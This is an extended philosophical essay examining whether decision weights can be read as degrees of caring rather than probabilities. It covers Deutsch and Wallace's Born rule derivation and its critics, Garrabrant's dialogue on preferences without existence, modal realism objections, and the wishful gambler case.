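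The first axiom implies that Alice is indifferent between the two bets with erasure. The other two imply that adding the erasure doesn't change a bet's value. She must therefore value A and B equally, which means she cares equally about branches of equal weight.

Next, suppose bet C pays the prize in a branch of weight 2/3 and nothing in a branch of weight 1/3. The winner can make another measurement that splits her branch into two of weight 1/3, leaving three equally weighted branches, two of them with a prize. Bet D produces the same arrangement directly by paying the prize on two of a measurement's three equally weighted outcomes. The winner of C doesn't mind the extra measurement, so C is worth as much as D, and its prize must count for two thirds. Wallace extends the result to other weights and shows that a rational agent maximises expected utility calculated with the branch weights.

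The argument relies on every outcome being real, because that preserves the symmetry between outcomes. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace, 2005) contrasts this with the roll of a die. The symmetry of a die cannot by itself prove that its faces are equally likely, because only one face will come up, which breaks the symmetry. The paper is unpublished and carries a warning not to assume that Wallace still endorses it.

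Wallace's theorem rules out the obvious alternative of counting branches and caring about each equally. If a prize of utility r goes to one of two branches, a branch counter values the bet at r/2. If the winner then makes an irrelevant measurement that splits the winning branch in two, two of three branches have the prize and the value rises to 2r/3, although nobody is better off. There is also no definite number of branches to count, because decoherence separates branches only approximately, and a slightly finer description can divide one branch into many without changing their total weight. Greaves also accepts this objection.

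### Disputes over the axioms

Greaves agreed with Deutsch's conclusion but did not think his proof compels anyone to accept it. His version assumes "measurement neutrality", which requires an agent not to care how a device measures a quantity as long as the state, the quantity and the payoffs are the same. But different devices can produce different patterns of branching. Someone who cares about the pattern therefore has a reason to care which device is used, and the axiom simply assumes that she shouldn't. Greaves recommended accepting the Born rule for concern as more or less basic, partly because plausible alternatives are so hard to find. She compared it to concern for one's own future, which most people accept without a proof.

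Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, attacked Wallace's axioms by constructing agents who break the Born rule. One of them, the Egalitarian, wants his descendants to fare as equally as possible. He prefers a game that pays $2 in one branch and $3 in another of equal weight to a game that pays $1 and $4, although both average $2.50 and he values money in proportion to its amount. He violates diachronic consistency because his successors will each care only about their own descendants, not about equality between the branches.

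Wallace defends the axiom by arguing that people branch all the time, so widespread conflict with their successors would make it impossible to act at all. The same argument counts against a rule that the philosopher David Albert invented as a counterexample, which multiplies each branch's weight by the agent's body mass there. An agent who weighs 60 kg in one of two equally weighted branches and 90 kg in the other would care about them in the proportion 0.4 to 0.6. Wallace points out that she would want her lucky successors to gain weight and her unlucky ones to diet, and might hire minders to make them do it.

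Finkelstein replies that an agent who obeys the Born rule also has a concern that her successors lack. She cares about the weights of future branches, but nobody living in a branch knows its weight or cares about it. Wallace had considered this worry in 2005 by imagining a device that displays the weight of one's branch and asking why anyone should care about the reading. He answered that such a device is impossible in quantum mechanics, because a branch can always be subdivided and has no single weight. This answer rules out the device but doesn't give a reason to care about weight.

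Another of Finkelstein's agents, the Stoic, satisfies all of Wallace's axioms. He reasons that whatever game he plays, there will be some branch of minuscule weight in which all the money in the universe tunnels into his pocket, and he always expects to end up there. So he is indifferent between all games, even though he would rather receive $1 than nothing. The theorem holds for him with a utility function that gives every reward the same value. Ruling him out requires assuming that the utilities in the theorem match how much the agent actually values the rewards. Finkelstein calls the note "somewhat-lighthearted", but Savage's theorem has the same gap, because preferences between acts don't determine what the utilities mean.

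The argument may also be circular. Wallace relies on decoherence to define the branches, and Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, repeats an earlier critic's suspicion that this already uses the Born rule. Greaves had noticed a similar difficulty. Interference may be common between branches of very low weight, so anyone who treats branches as separate needs a reason to neglect the low-weight ones, and the usual reason is that they are improbable.

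### Price's objection

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, asks why a branch's weight should matter to someone who cares about other people. In an ordinary gamble, we discount the interests of an unlikely victim because he probably won't exist. If the gamble goes well, the victim never exists, and Price says he has no duty of care to "a Man Who Never Was". On the many-worlds view, the victim in a low-weight branch does exist and really suffers. Greaves therefore needs a reason for neglecting him that is as good as being confident he doesn't exist, but that still applies when we are certain he does. Price doesn't see how it helps to say that there is "less of" him.

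Price imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to copy his remaining leg, and he is happy to accept the small risk of a bad result. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. This makes him much less happy, and he feels no better on hearing that the ward is in another branch, which has very low weight.

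For Price, a choice between quantum bets is therefore like dividing goods among a group of people. He compares leaving $1,000 to each of seven children with leaving $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second bequest makes no child worse off, yet many people would think it unjust. Under many worlds, agents can have preferences about something new, the whole branching universe. They may prefer to maximise a weighted sum over its branches, but rationality does not require this, just as it does not require a parent to choose the larger bequest.

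Wallace answers that an agent with Price's worries can count suffering as worse. Suppose a bet gives a benefit of 1 in branches of total weight 0.99 and causes suffering in the remaining 0.01. If the suffering counts as −10, the bet is worth 0.89. If it counts as −100, the bet is worth −0.01 and she should refuse. She breaks Wallace's continuity axiom only if she would refuse the bet however small the weight of the branches with suffering.

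This deals with harm but not with fairness. If more money is better for each child, no sum of separate utilities can rank the equal bequest above the larger one. The preference depends on how the recipients compare, as it did for the agent who wanted to maximise the product of chocolate in two programs.

Greaves also replied that in the quantum case all the recipients are the agent herself. Price answers that decision theory depends on what she cares about when she chooses, whoever the recipients are, and that she may weigh her successors' interests by a different method from her children's but doesn't have to. Price's argument is persuasive against Deutsch and Wallace's claim that reason compels an agent to use the Born weights. It is weaker against Greaves, who had already given up that claim and argued only that caring by weight is the most sensible policy available.

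### Evidence when every result occurs

Physicists believe quantum mechanics largely because observed frequencies match the Born rule. If branch weights only describe how much to care about each branch, it is unclear why a match should support the theory, which also implies that other observers see no match. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) shows how much the frequency a typical observer sees depends on the choice of measure. If a measurement with two outcomes is repeated N times, there are 2^N possible records, each with its own observer. If "up" has a weight of 0.9, the Born rule predicts about 90% "up". But if we count every observer once, almost all see about 50% when N is large. If we weight observers by squared amplitude instead, almost all the weight belongs to those who see about 90%. The paper argues that nothing in many worlds privileges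 the squared-amplitude measure, though it does not recommend counting observers equally.

In *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves separates the epistemic problem from the practical question of how to act, and argues that a solution to the practical question also solves the epistemic problem. She considers an agent who is unsure whether the universe branches. The agent has a "quasi-credence" for each complete history, which is a path through time that follows one branch at every split. The agent divides their quasi-credence according to the chances within a theory that has chances, and according to the branch weights within a branching theory. The part within a branching theory is the agent's caring measure. When the agent sees a result, they update their quasi-credences in the usual Bayesian way.

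Suppose she gives probability one half to many-worlds quantum mechanics and one half to a rival theory without branches. The frequencies will either match the Born rule or not. A match has weight 0.9 under many-worlds and a chance of 0.3 under the rival. If she instead gives each result probability 1 under many-worlds, because both are certain to occur somewhere, her confidence in many-worlds would change as follows.

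| Result she sees | Using "it occurs on some branch" | Using branch weights |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| No match | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.125 |

The first method is useless as a test, because many worlds gains support whatever she sees. The second treats the weights as it would treat chances. Greaves's 2003 paper had defended the second method with a betting argument. Before a measurement, the agent accepts bets at odds set by her caring measure. If seeing the result changes her confidence in the theory in any way other than the one this method prescribes, a bookmaker can offer a series of bets that she will accept and that lose her money on every branch. Greaves admits that this argument does not work against someone who regards the results as irrelevant and never changes her mind.

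Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, developed a general account of how evidence supports theories with or without branching. Their account does not assume that many worlds is true, since the evidence for quantum mechanics is itself in question. They conclude that statistics can confirm a branching theory in the same way that statistics can confirm a theory with chances.

Critics have objected to the way this account uses the weights. Dawid and Thébault (2014) describe Greaves and Myrvold as giving branches primitive weights that follow the Born rule but are not probabilities. Dawid and Thébault also argue that the Deutsch–Wallace theorem is either redundant or in conflict with the way we generally infer chances from frequencies. A later paper, *Is the Deutsch Wallace theorem redundant*, rejects both charges. Adrian Kent's *One world versus many* (2009) endorses Albert's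 simpler point that justifying behaviour suited to a certain kind of world does not show that the world is of that kind. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that physicists need a link between an outcome's weight and how strongly they should expect it, but thinks this link can be neither a basic norm nor a theorem about rational action. He suggests treating the weights as something like chances instead.

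If the agent in the example above cared equally about the branches with and without a match, the 0.9 would become 0.5, and seeing a match would raise her confidence only to 0.625. The strength of the evidence would then depend on what she cared about. Greaves avoids this by holding that reason requires concern to follow the weights. Her answer on confirmation is explicitly conditional on solving the practical problem, so anyone who accepts Price's objection has no reason to accept that answer.

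### From branches to possible worlds

Greaves's work supports the caring reading of an updateless prior in one respect, by showing that an agent can maximise a weighted sum without being uncertain about anything the weights describe. In Dai's version of the reading, where all possible worlds are real, the agent is in much the same position as Alice.

Unlike an updateless agent's concern, Alice's changes over time. In Greaves's formal account, the caring measure covers only branches in the future of the agent's present branch. Suppose Omega runs the counterfactual mugging with a quantum measurement instead of a coin. Before the measurement, Alice cares equally about both successors and wants the one who sees tails to pay. Afterwards, that successor has no future selves in the heads branch, so she will refuse if she cares only about her own future. To pay for the sake of the successor in the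 heads branch, she must still care about someone who is neither herself nor her descendant, and Parfit's account of survival doesn't require this. One consideration in favour of paying, close to Wallace's defence of diachronic consistency, is that she and the earlier Alice will agree if her concern stays fixed.

The derivation of the weights carries over even less well. Deutsch and Wallace need two bets that leave a single universe in the same physical state once the agent has erased the records. Separate possible worlds are not parts of a common quantum state, so giving a prize to someone in one world and giving it to someone in another remain different outcomes whatever the agent erases. No physical theory assigns weights to these worlds as quantum mechanics does to branches, so an updateless agent has to get its caring weights from somewhere else.

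The other worlds may also not exist. Price holds that decision theory lets agents care about anything, provided that it is real, and adds in a footnote that it would be interesting to ask how this applies to merely possible things. He argues against Greaves that people in low-weight branches exist, so we may not ignore them. For an agent that believes only one world is actual, the same reasoning supports ignoring everyone in the others. Anyone who defends the caring reading without modal realism has to deny that a person's non-existence is reason enough not to care what happens to him.

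## Garrabrant's world that nobody simulates

Price let agents care about anything, provided that it is real. Scott Garrabrant dropped this condition in *Preferences without Existence*, a dialogue posted on LessWrong in 2014. Like Tegmark, Garrabrant believed that every mathematical structure exists, but also that no "reality fluid" makes some structures exist more than others. Garrabrant invited readers to explain why this was completely wrong, and the post received about a hundred comments.

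### A hope that outlives the simulation

The two speakers, A and B, begin with the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to one simple rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* uses the same example to explain Tegmark's hypothesis, since our universe also consists of a starting condition and rules for what happens next.

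A tells B that creatures evolve if the grid starts with a 2,791 by 2,791 square of live cells and runs for long enough. (Garrabrant notes that this is not true.) A's colleagues have simulated the creatures up to a moment when one creature has worked out how to build a device that would destroy their universe. Other creatures are trying to stop him, and B hopes they succeed.

A then takes away B's ordinary reasons for caring. The project becomes secret, so B will never learn what happens to the creatures, but B still hopes they live. Next, A says the project has been cancelled and insists that the creatures cannot survive because nobody is simulating them any more. B answers that the hope was never about the simulation. The starting square and the rule determine every later step, whether or not anyone computes it, and B hopes those steps contain long and happy lives.

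A then corrects a mistake, saying that the rule is not the Game of Life but a similar one that takes millions of bits to describe. B still hopes the creatures survive, "but not nearly as much", because B prefers rich worlds that grow out of simple beginnings. B calls this a personal preference and denies that it is really a probability measure. Even if our universe were the only thing that existed, B would want simple laws to lead to happy creatures. A shares this wish but considers it negligible compared with wishes about things that really exist. B replies that what A calls existence is not a real thing.

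### Preparing instead of anticipating

A can see how B can have preferences without appealing to existence, but not how B can have beliefs. If no world exists more than another, B seems to have no grounds for expecting the sun to rise.

B's answer relies on the formula for UDT. Let K(w) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the world w. An agent that believes in the simplicity prior gives w a probability proportional to 2^(−K(w)) and ranks policies by

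Σ 2^(−K(w)) × U(w, π).

B cares about each world in proportion to the same number, so B ranks policies by the same sum. In the comments, Garrabrant described universes with 20 fewer bits as a million times as important. This fits a weight that halves with each additional bit, since 2^20 is 1,048,576.

One reader pointed out that the weights need a bounded total to rank policies over infinitely many worlds. Garrabrant's multiverse is too big to form a set, but Garrabrant replied that a finite mind looks at only a small piece of it. To Garrabrant, a limit on one person's concern seemed less arbitrary than a limit built into the universe.

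Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, imagines a world that is like ours until purple pumpkins start falling from the sky. Suppose this exception adds 40 bits to the program, cutting the world's weight to about a trillionth of ours, and that wearing a helmet all day has a value of -1, or 1,000,000 for anyone a pumpkin would have hit. After weighting, the helmet loses 1 in the ordinary world and gains about 0.000001 in the pumpkin world. Someone with ordinary beliefs leaves the helmet at home because she expects no pumpkins. B also leaves it at home, but because B cares very little about what happens in the pumpkin world. B prepares for simple things to happen and asks how that differs from anticipating them. A feels that there is a difference but can't say what it is.

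One difference is that an anticipation can be wrong. If pumpkins do fall, the person who expected an ordinary afternoon had a false expectation, while B had merely attended to other cases. A comes close to this point by asking whether it isn't extremely unlikely that we would seem to live in a simple world, if simple worlds don't exist any more than complicated ones. B asks "Unlikely by what measure?" and concedes that this gets a little fuzzy. Benya adds that orderly experiences are among those that occur in such a multiverse, so having them does not count against it. That is true, but a person standing under the pumpkins could say the same of disorderly experiences. Greaves found the same defect in testing many worlds by whether a result "occurs on some branch".

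Benya also shows that acting as if one's world is simple is different from having reason to think it is. Suppose physicists discover a simple program that fits all their experiments. In another world with the same laws, somebody intervened long ago so that orchids never evolved. The physicists there find the same program and assume it generates their world, but it generates the one with orchids. We could be in the same position because of some other intervention. On B's view, people in all these worlds should still act as if they live in the simple one, because B cares most about the results there.

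A commenter drew a more troubling conclusion from this. A rough simulation of a person's neurons might almost always make the same choices as the person herself, who is made of quantum particles. If the simulation belongs to a much simpler world, she should choose mainly for that world's sake. Garrabrant found this plausible, but thought we understand far too little to start sacrificing our own world for others.

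Also, probably nobody's concern falls as fast as the formula requires. If the creatures' rule takes a million more bits than the Game of Life, halving the weight for each bit divides B's hope by a number with about 301,000 digits, a far greater reduction than "not nearly as much" suggests. Benya tests the rate by imagining that a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in a multiverse without reality fluid. One could plan to treat existence as important until something like this happens. If concern halves with every bit, the plan is silly, because worlds with such a voice hardly matter. But Benya finds the plan rather good, since a simple world with one disorderly event seems to matter nearly as much as the same world without it.

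Dai, commenting on Benya's post, suspected that the simplicity prior might be a distraction. It was originally appealing because it is never too different from the right prior, whichever that is, provided a computer program can calculate it. Dai suggested that something similar holds for concern. A brain contains a finite amount of information, so nobody can spread concern over the worlds in a way too different from the simplicity prior. An agent that cares about worlds according to their simplicity may therefore look reasonable to us and still have the wrong values.

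### Three separable claims

B's position combines three independent claims: people can have preferences about things that do not exist, the weights in a decision can be degrees of concern, and "exists" means only "is in my visible universe".

A already accepts that people can care about what does not exist. This doesn't change A's beliefs about which things are real, and adds only a small wish about mathematics. A participant in another forum discussion used a distant digit of π to argue for such preferences. Most people would pay a penny to save their loved ones if the digit is even, and another penny to save them if it is odd, though one of these cases is impossible. But not knowing the digit is enough to explain both payments. The example would be more convincing if people kept paying for the impossible case after calculating the digit.

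Greaves's Alice, with her two real successors, shows that weights can be concern even if everything the agent cares about exists.

Garrabrant explained the claim about existence when a reader asked whether the sentence "Paris exists but Minas Tirith doesn't" is true. Garrabrant accepted the sentence, taking it to mean that Paris is within the visible universe and Minas Tirith, a city in Tolkien's novels, is not. He rejected only the idea that things exist in some global sense that does not depend on the observer. The reader preferred to say that something exists if our best explanation of experience implies it. By that standard, galaxies too distant for us ever to see would exist.

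A person can accept something like Garrabrant's account of existence and still care only about their own surroundings. A commenter on another forum post, *Caring about possible people in far Worlds*, follows the writer Gary Drescher in calling a thing real if a chain of causal connections links it to the speaker, and says they care only about things that are real in this sense.

The claim about existence does not follow from B's hope, though the dialogue can make it seem to. B's continued hope after the simulation ends suggests that existence is not necessary for concern, but A can consistently add that it would be far better if the creatures also existed. An agent who agrees with B about preferences and weights, but with A about existence, faces a real puzzle about trade with a merely possible partner. On Garrabrant's view, a partner who doesn't exist differs little from one who is out of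 sight.

### Evolution and the taste for simplicity

The commenter cousin_it asked where a measure of concern over all possible worlds could have come from and, if evolution gave it to us, which of our ancestors (monkeys, fish or bacteria) already had it. It can't be a law that every mind cares more about simpler worlds, because one can build an updateless agent with any weights on worlds.

Garrabrant replied that in worlds where thinking in terms of simplicity works, evolution produces minds that think that way. Even bacteria depend on chemistry staying the same from one day to the next. But cousin_it objected that bacteria are adapted to their own environment, not to a mixture of all possible ones. Evolution resembles a learner that has already updated on a lot of evidence, so building a mind that starts again from the original prior would be wasteful.

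Garrabrant then argued that preferences about universes that don't contain us make no difference to our decisions, so evolution would not have selected against them. This explains how such preferences could survive, but not why anyone would have them. They might be a by-product of a mathematician's sense of elegance. Another commenter thought this sense was useful because simple models are easier to remember and reason with.

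A comment under *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* gives an explanation that doesn't rely on possible worlds. An agent carries a map of its surroundings, and evolution probably built the procedure for updating the map to favour simple events. If an agent has the same map in two worlds, it will act the same way in both, so there is no use in distinguishing them when we describe how it reasons. This explains well why we expect simple things, but it helps B less, because B wants to care more about one distant world than another and needs worlds to do so.

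### People in complicated worlds

Several readers objected that B gives people less weight because their physics is complicated. A commenter named Kutta granted that humans like simple laws, but denied that this has much to do with how we care about each other. Kutta argued that a person is a high-level thing, and that it makes little sense to care less about her because of the rules her particles obey. Another commenter considered adopting Garrabrant's view but decided against it for this reason. He said that people in complicated worlds may be less beautiful in some abstract way, but that he should help them if he can and feel bad if he doesn't.

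Dai asked what it would mean to care about everyone equally when there are infinitely many worlds, and suggested treating every infinite string of 0s and 1s as a program. Half of one's concern goes to the strings that begin with 0 and half to those that begin with 1. Each further digit divides the concern equally again, so no string gets more than any other. But a computer may need to read only the beginning of a string. If 101 is enough to produce a certain world, then every string that starts with 101 produces it, and the world receives 1/8 of the total. A world that needs 23 digits receives 1/8,388,608, about a million times less. Equal concern for strings therefore gives a simplicity prior over worlds. Dai proposed saying that simple worlds have more copies, which some people might find easier to accept than reality fluid or unequal concern.

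Garrabrant adopted the calculation but would not say that some worlds have more copies than others, because there is no fact about which of two infinite collections is larger. For example, we can match every even number with ten odd numbers without using any odd number twice, and we can also match every odd number with ten even numbers in the same way. Anyone who complains that complicated worlds get less than their share must first choose a way to measure shares, and Garrabrant considered the equal division of strings the fairest.

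This weakens both the complaint and Dai's defence. If the number of copies is a real fact about the worlds, it is hard to distinguish from reality fluid. If it isn't, fairness to strings is only one way of weighting the worlds, and a person in the 23-digit world can ask why digits that no machine reads should give more weight to people in the other.

In a further exchange about unread digits, one commenter wanted to count each distinct world once and still find that most worlds look simple to their inhabitants. We can add unnoticeable exceptions to any simple world, such as an extra photon at one spot in the year 3243. A simpler world leaves more room for such additions within a program of a given length, so it has more near-copies. A critic replied that one must also count obvious exceptions, such as a giant black hole at the same spot. Worse, a short instruction to copy the rest of the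 program to the output turns any random string into a world with no order. The argument is incomplete because the commenter never showed that simple-looking programs outnumber those with obvious exceptions or no order.

### What Demski would do if existence meant nothing

B assures A that the view "adds up to normality", meaning that someone who adopts it will go on behaving as before. Abram Demski, who later wrote *Complete Class*, disagreed. His first reaction was to ask what happens if some things do exist. He would change the way he cares about things if he discovered that existence is meaningless or that all possibilities exist equally.

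The disagreement is about what people valued before they heard the argument. Garrabrant treats a person's old probabilities as if they had been degrees of concern all along, so the person loses nothing by giving up the idea of existence. Demski cared about things because they exist. If nothing fits that description, Demski has to find new things to care about, and simplicity weights are one option among many. B's kind of normality is also easy to obtain. The commenter who gave up the view observed that for any wacky set of beliefs one can choose values that lead to ordinary behaviour, as the rescaling identity implies.

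Demski also thought evidence could support the claim about existence. In *Theory of Nothing*, Russell Standish offers a derivation of the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, from assumptions about an ideal observer. Demski would have counted a successful derivation as strong evidence that we are observers in a multiverse of mathematical structures. But Standish assumes complex numbers instead of deriving them, so Demski was not convinced.

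Benya likewise thinks a multiverse without reality fluid is much more likely than the alternatives, but is not certain, and wants to keep investigating in case existence matters after all. This confidence is hard to read as concern, because it is about whether things can exist to different degrees, not about how much Benya cares about one mathematical structure compared with another. Someone who is unsure whether the caring reading is correct seems to need at least one ordinary probability.

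### Uncertainty about one's own algorithm

Squark, another commenter, disputed the claim that the weights can all be measures of concern. The usual formulation of UDT assumes that the agent knows its own decision algorithm, but real agents don't, so they have to average over the algorithms they might be running. Squark held that this "introspective uncertainty" cannot become part of the utility function and is strongly correlated with uncertainty about which world the agent is in. If so, uncertainty about worlds cannot become part of it either.

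Suppose an agent thinks its algorithm is equally likely to be careful or hasty. Careful algorithms mostly arise in world 1, so if the agent is careful, world 1 has a weight of 0.8 and world 2 has a weight of 0.2. If the agent is hasty, the weights are reversed. No single caring weight for world 1 fits both cases.

The caring reading is still algebraically possible here, because the rescaling identity also holds for pairs of algorithms and worlds. The agent could care about world 1 four times as much as world 2 if it is careful, and a quarter as much if it is hasty. But concern that depends on a fact the agent has not yet discovered about itself looks a lot like evidence. A defender could answer that an agent's values are part of its algorithm, so an agent that learns which algorithm it runs may well learn what it cares about.

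Garrabrant did not see the purpose of introspective uncertainty and waited for Squark's details. In a formal model that Squark posted on the forum, one random program produces the agent's algorithm and another produces the physical world, with separate simplicity priors. The two are connected through the agent's uncertainty about what follows logically from its algorithm. In this model the weights on physical worlds don't depend on the algorithm, so they can still be read as concern. The uncertainty about algorithms and logic remains probability. Garrabrant had already made an exception for logical uncertainty, much as Dai's first version of UDT had its "mathematical intuition".

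### Whether anything depends on us

If every possible world exists anyway, choosing may seem pointless. *Caring about possible people in far Worlds* states the problem this way: all possible people exist, or do whatever else makes them matter morally, and we cannot affect what is possible, so we cannot affect what matters. The post says reality fluid does not solve the problem, because our decisions could change only how much of it one outcome has relative to another, whereas what matters should be an absolute amount. A commenter replied that weight is also relative, to a kilogram or a pound, and that this creates no philosophical difficulty.

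Robert Adams had raised the issue decades earlier against David Lewis, the best-known defender of modal realism. Lewis held that "actual" works like "here". It refers to whichever world the speaker is in, as "here" refers to wherever the speaker is. People in every world therefore speak truly when they call themselves actual, so nobody needs to worry about being merely possible. Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, objected that we take the difference between Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz to be more than a difference in how they are related to us, and that our values reflect this. The sorrows of a fictional character may move us, but we do not really believe it is bad that evils occur in a world that is not actual. Adams also asked what is wrong with bringing about evils in our world if the same evils will occur in some other world anyway.

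Adams's remark about fiction directly contradicts B's hope. B thinks it would be bad if the doomsday device worked in a universe that nobody simulates. Neither argues for this starting point. Adams appeals to what we normally believe, and B to what B finds on reflection.

Lewis replied in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that the objection is wrong about what people want. sordavie (2004), in *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism*, quotes Lewis's example of wanting to live. This want is "egocentric", so a life elsewhere among the worlds does not satisfy it. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, compares it to a lottery. A player knows that somebody else will win if she doesn't, but she wants to win herself. Lewis says of evils in other worlds that "they aren't your evils". He adds that wanting the whole system of worlds to be a certain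 way is futile, because it could not have been different.

This works well for self-interest. Cresswell finds it strange as a claim about morality, because it sounds like the view that we are responsible only for our own people, which many reject when discussing poverty abroad. Mark Heller had illustrated the moral problem in 2003 with a case of two drowning children. Roz can save one on Earth, and Lisa can save the other on a distant planet. A pair of linked electrons in their brains guarantees that exactly one of the women will choose to help. Heller thinks that Roz may have no clear duty to save the child in front of her, and that modal realism puts all of us in her position.

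Cresswell answers that Heller treats other possible worlds as distant parts of the actual one. For a modal realist, "if I don't save her, my counterpart in another world will" means only "I could have saved her". Roz can be blamed only if she could have saved the child, so this doesn't excuse her. Under the rule Cresswell adopts, Roz ought to save the child if some world open to her where she does so is better than every one where she doesn't. The rule requires a way to rank worlds, and it applies whether or not they exist.

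Neither reply helps an updateless agent much. Lewis preserves the point of choosing by limiting concern to one's own world, but then an agent who has seen tails would have no reason to pay Omega. Cresswell ranks worlds one at a time, while UDT adds up outcomes across many worlds. B's hope for the creatures is also a wish about a mathematical fact, the kind of wish Lewis calls futile.

At the end of the dialogue, B answers that the output of B's decision procedure is a piece of mathematics, and that B has the power to determine it. Participants in an earlier forum discussion disagreed about whether this is real control. One said that whether he has an odd or even number of eyes open is a mathematical function of him, but that he would not say he controls the function unless, for instance, a light showed its value. Another replied that decision theory needs a notion of control only to connect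 decisions with whatever the agent values, so if the agent values an abstraction, the notion has to cover abstractions.

Caring weights can then answer Adams's question. Suppose a simple program produces a world in which Roz's decision procedure determines whether she saves a child. A second program is 20 bits longer because it contains an exception that makes someone just like Roz do the opposite. Whatever the procedure recommends, one child lives and another drowns. If both worlds count equally, the choice makes no difference, as Adams feared. If concern halves with each extra bit, a rescue in the simple world counts about a million times as much as a rescue in the second, so Roz has a strong reason to save the child in the simple world. But according to the modal realist, the child who then drowns in the second world is just as real, and she counts for so little only because her world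 takes 20 more bits to describe.

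## Choosing the weights freely

Garrabrant's weights halve with each extra bit because Garrabrant finds simple worlds more important. Someone with other tastes could choose other weights. A gambler might care only about the worlds where he wins, and staking everything he owns would then seem rational.

### The wishful gambler

One reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked whether, on the caring reading, a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste, since God exists in some possible worlds. Dai replied that on this reading we have to use moral philosophy to choose the weights, as we already do to choose the utility function. An agent can still reason well or badly about what its weights imply. Another reader complained that the simplicity prior allows horrible things to happen to people, and preferred a "wishful thinking" prior under which everything works out.

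Dai answered that this was not the reader's actual prior, because the reader also cared about worlds where things go badly and wanted to improve them. The reader asked why anyone should work on the hard worlds when there are infinitely many where one wins easily. Dai then asked whether the reader would put all their money into lottery tickets if somebody proved that all possible worlds are real and that they had to make decisions according to how much they cared about each. If the reader would carry on as before, Dai argued, they already cared more about simple worlds. The reader conceded that this was a good point.

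The test works on people who would carry on as before, but it gives no argument against someone who would buy the tickets. Garrabrant's readers raised that case in 2014, asking why one shouldn't walk into a casino and care very hard about winning. Squark replied that this misdescribes the attitude, because a person with such weights finds everything unimportant if he loses, rather than preferring winning to losing.

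A roulette wheel with 37 numbers shows the difference. A $100 bet on 17 brings a profit of $3,500 if the ball lands there and loses the $100 otherwise. With equal weights on the numbers, the bet is worth

(1/37) × $3,500 − (36/37) × $100 = −$2.70.

Someone who badly wants to win may put a high utility on winning and still mind losing the rent money. The gambler instead gives a weight of, say, 0.999 to the worlds where 17 comes up and 0.001 to the rest. These weights multiply everything that happens in a world, including his headaches. He would rather lose his house in the losing worlds than have a headache in the winning ones, unless losing the house is at least 999 times as bad. If he gives the losing worlds no weight, he has no reason to get out of the way of a bus once he has lost. A commenter under Dai's post found this bizarre, because we normally expect people who care about living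 until tomorrow to be careful.

The gambler also need not be an optimist, and may calculate perfectly and know that the wheel is fair. Dai explained ordinary wishful thinking, by contrast, as a flaw in how evolution built us, in which part of the brain rewards us for anticipating good things and so makes us miscalculate what our prior implies.

### What consistency rules out

Consistency does rule out one version of the gambler who cares about whichever worlds contain a win for the number he has bet on. Let W be the total weight and W₁₇ the weight of the worlds where 17 comes up. A $1 bet on 17 is worth 35 × W₁₇ − (W − W₁₇), or 36 × W₁₇ − W, so it is attractive only if W₁₇ is more than W/36. Bets on all 37 numbers can't be attractive at once, because the weights would then add up to more than W. A casino could exploit this gambler by selling him a $1 bet on each number. He would pay $37 and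 get back $36 wherever the ball landed.

A gambler who settles on 17 in advance avoids this trap. He never accepts a set of bets that loses money in every world he might be in, because he does well in the worlds where 17 comes up. His policy is also admissible in the sense of the complete class theorem, as long as he gives the losing worlds some positive weight, even a trillionth. Only the bet shows that he cares about unusual things. After a loss, he looks for a job and somewhere to sleep, because the worlds he might then be in all have tiny weights, but those weights can be in the same proportions as anyone else's.

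The commenter cousin_it suggested arguing that coin flips still behave like coin flips when a stupid person always bets on heads. They do, and most gamblers who always bet on 17 will be poor after a few hundred spins. But "most" here means counting worlds equally or weighting them by their probabilities, and the gambler does neither. If the wheel depended on a quantum measurement, Deutsch and Wallace's axioms would require him to care about each branch in proportion to its weight, but those axioms don't apply to separate possible worlds.

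In another forum discussion, two participants disagreed about whether an ordinary person could gain anything by acquiring the gambler's weights. One said that this is impossible, since a changed preference would no longer be yours. The other thought preferences were more malleable, and that a superintelligence might alter his brain until he cared far more about versions of himself who win each day's lottery, without any change more sudden than those he had already lived through. But he would have to judge the alteration by his present weights. If these are the usual ones, becoming the gambler means losing an average of $2.70 on every $100 he bets, which is a good reason to refuse. The gambler has an equally good reason, by his own weights, not to become like us.

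### A teapot and a particle collider

In a reply to *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, the commenter kokotajlod used the same freedom to defend an absurd belief. In the example, a man lives in a universe so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere in it. He believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. When challenged, he says that infinitely many copies of him live in solar systems with such a teapot, and that those are the copies he values.

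Garrabrant admitted that there was no objective difference between this defence and his own view, but compared the case to ethics. From his point of view, killing is bad and would still be bad if he came to approve of it. Likewise, from his point of view, simple worlds matter more and would still matter more if he changed his mind.

kokotajlod still counted the concession against the theory and asked what would become of scientific disagreement. Suppose people are divided over which simplicity prior to use, and the rival priors lead them to prepare for different results from a huge particle collider. On Garrabrant's view, their dispute is ethical, and running the experiment would not settle it. The people who had prepared for the wrong result would say that they must be in a more complicated world than they had hoped, and that they had never predicted anything. The experiment would still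 change what they did next, since their policy depends on what they observe. But nobody could say that one side had been right.

kokotajlod also made a bet. If someone proved that simple worlds really do exist to a greater degree, Garrabrant would stop caring about them more. Otherwise simplicity would count twice, and 20 extra bits would divide a world's importance by a trillion instead of a million. Garrabrant agreed. Each world has a single weight, and an objective weight would replace the subjective one. This makes Garrabrant's weights look less like values than like a substitute for a missing fact. People don't usually expect a discovery in physics to tell them how much to love their children.

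### From probabilities to UDASSA

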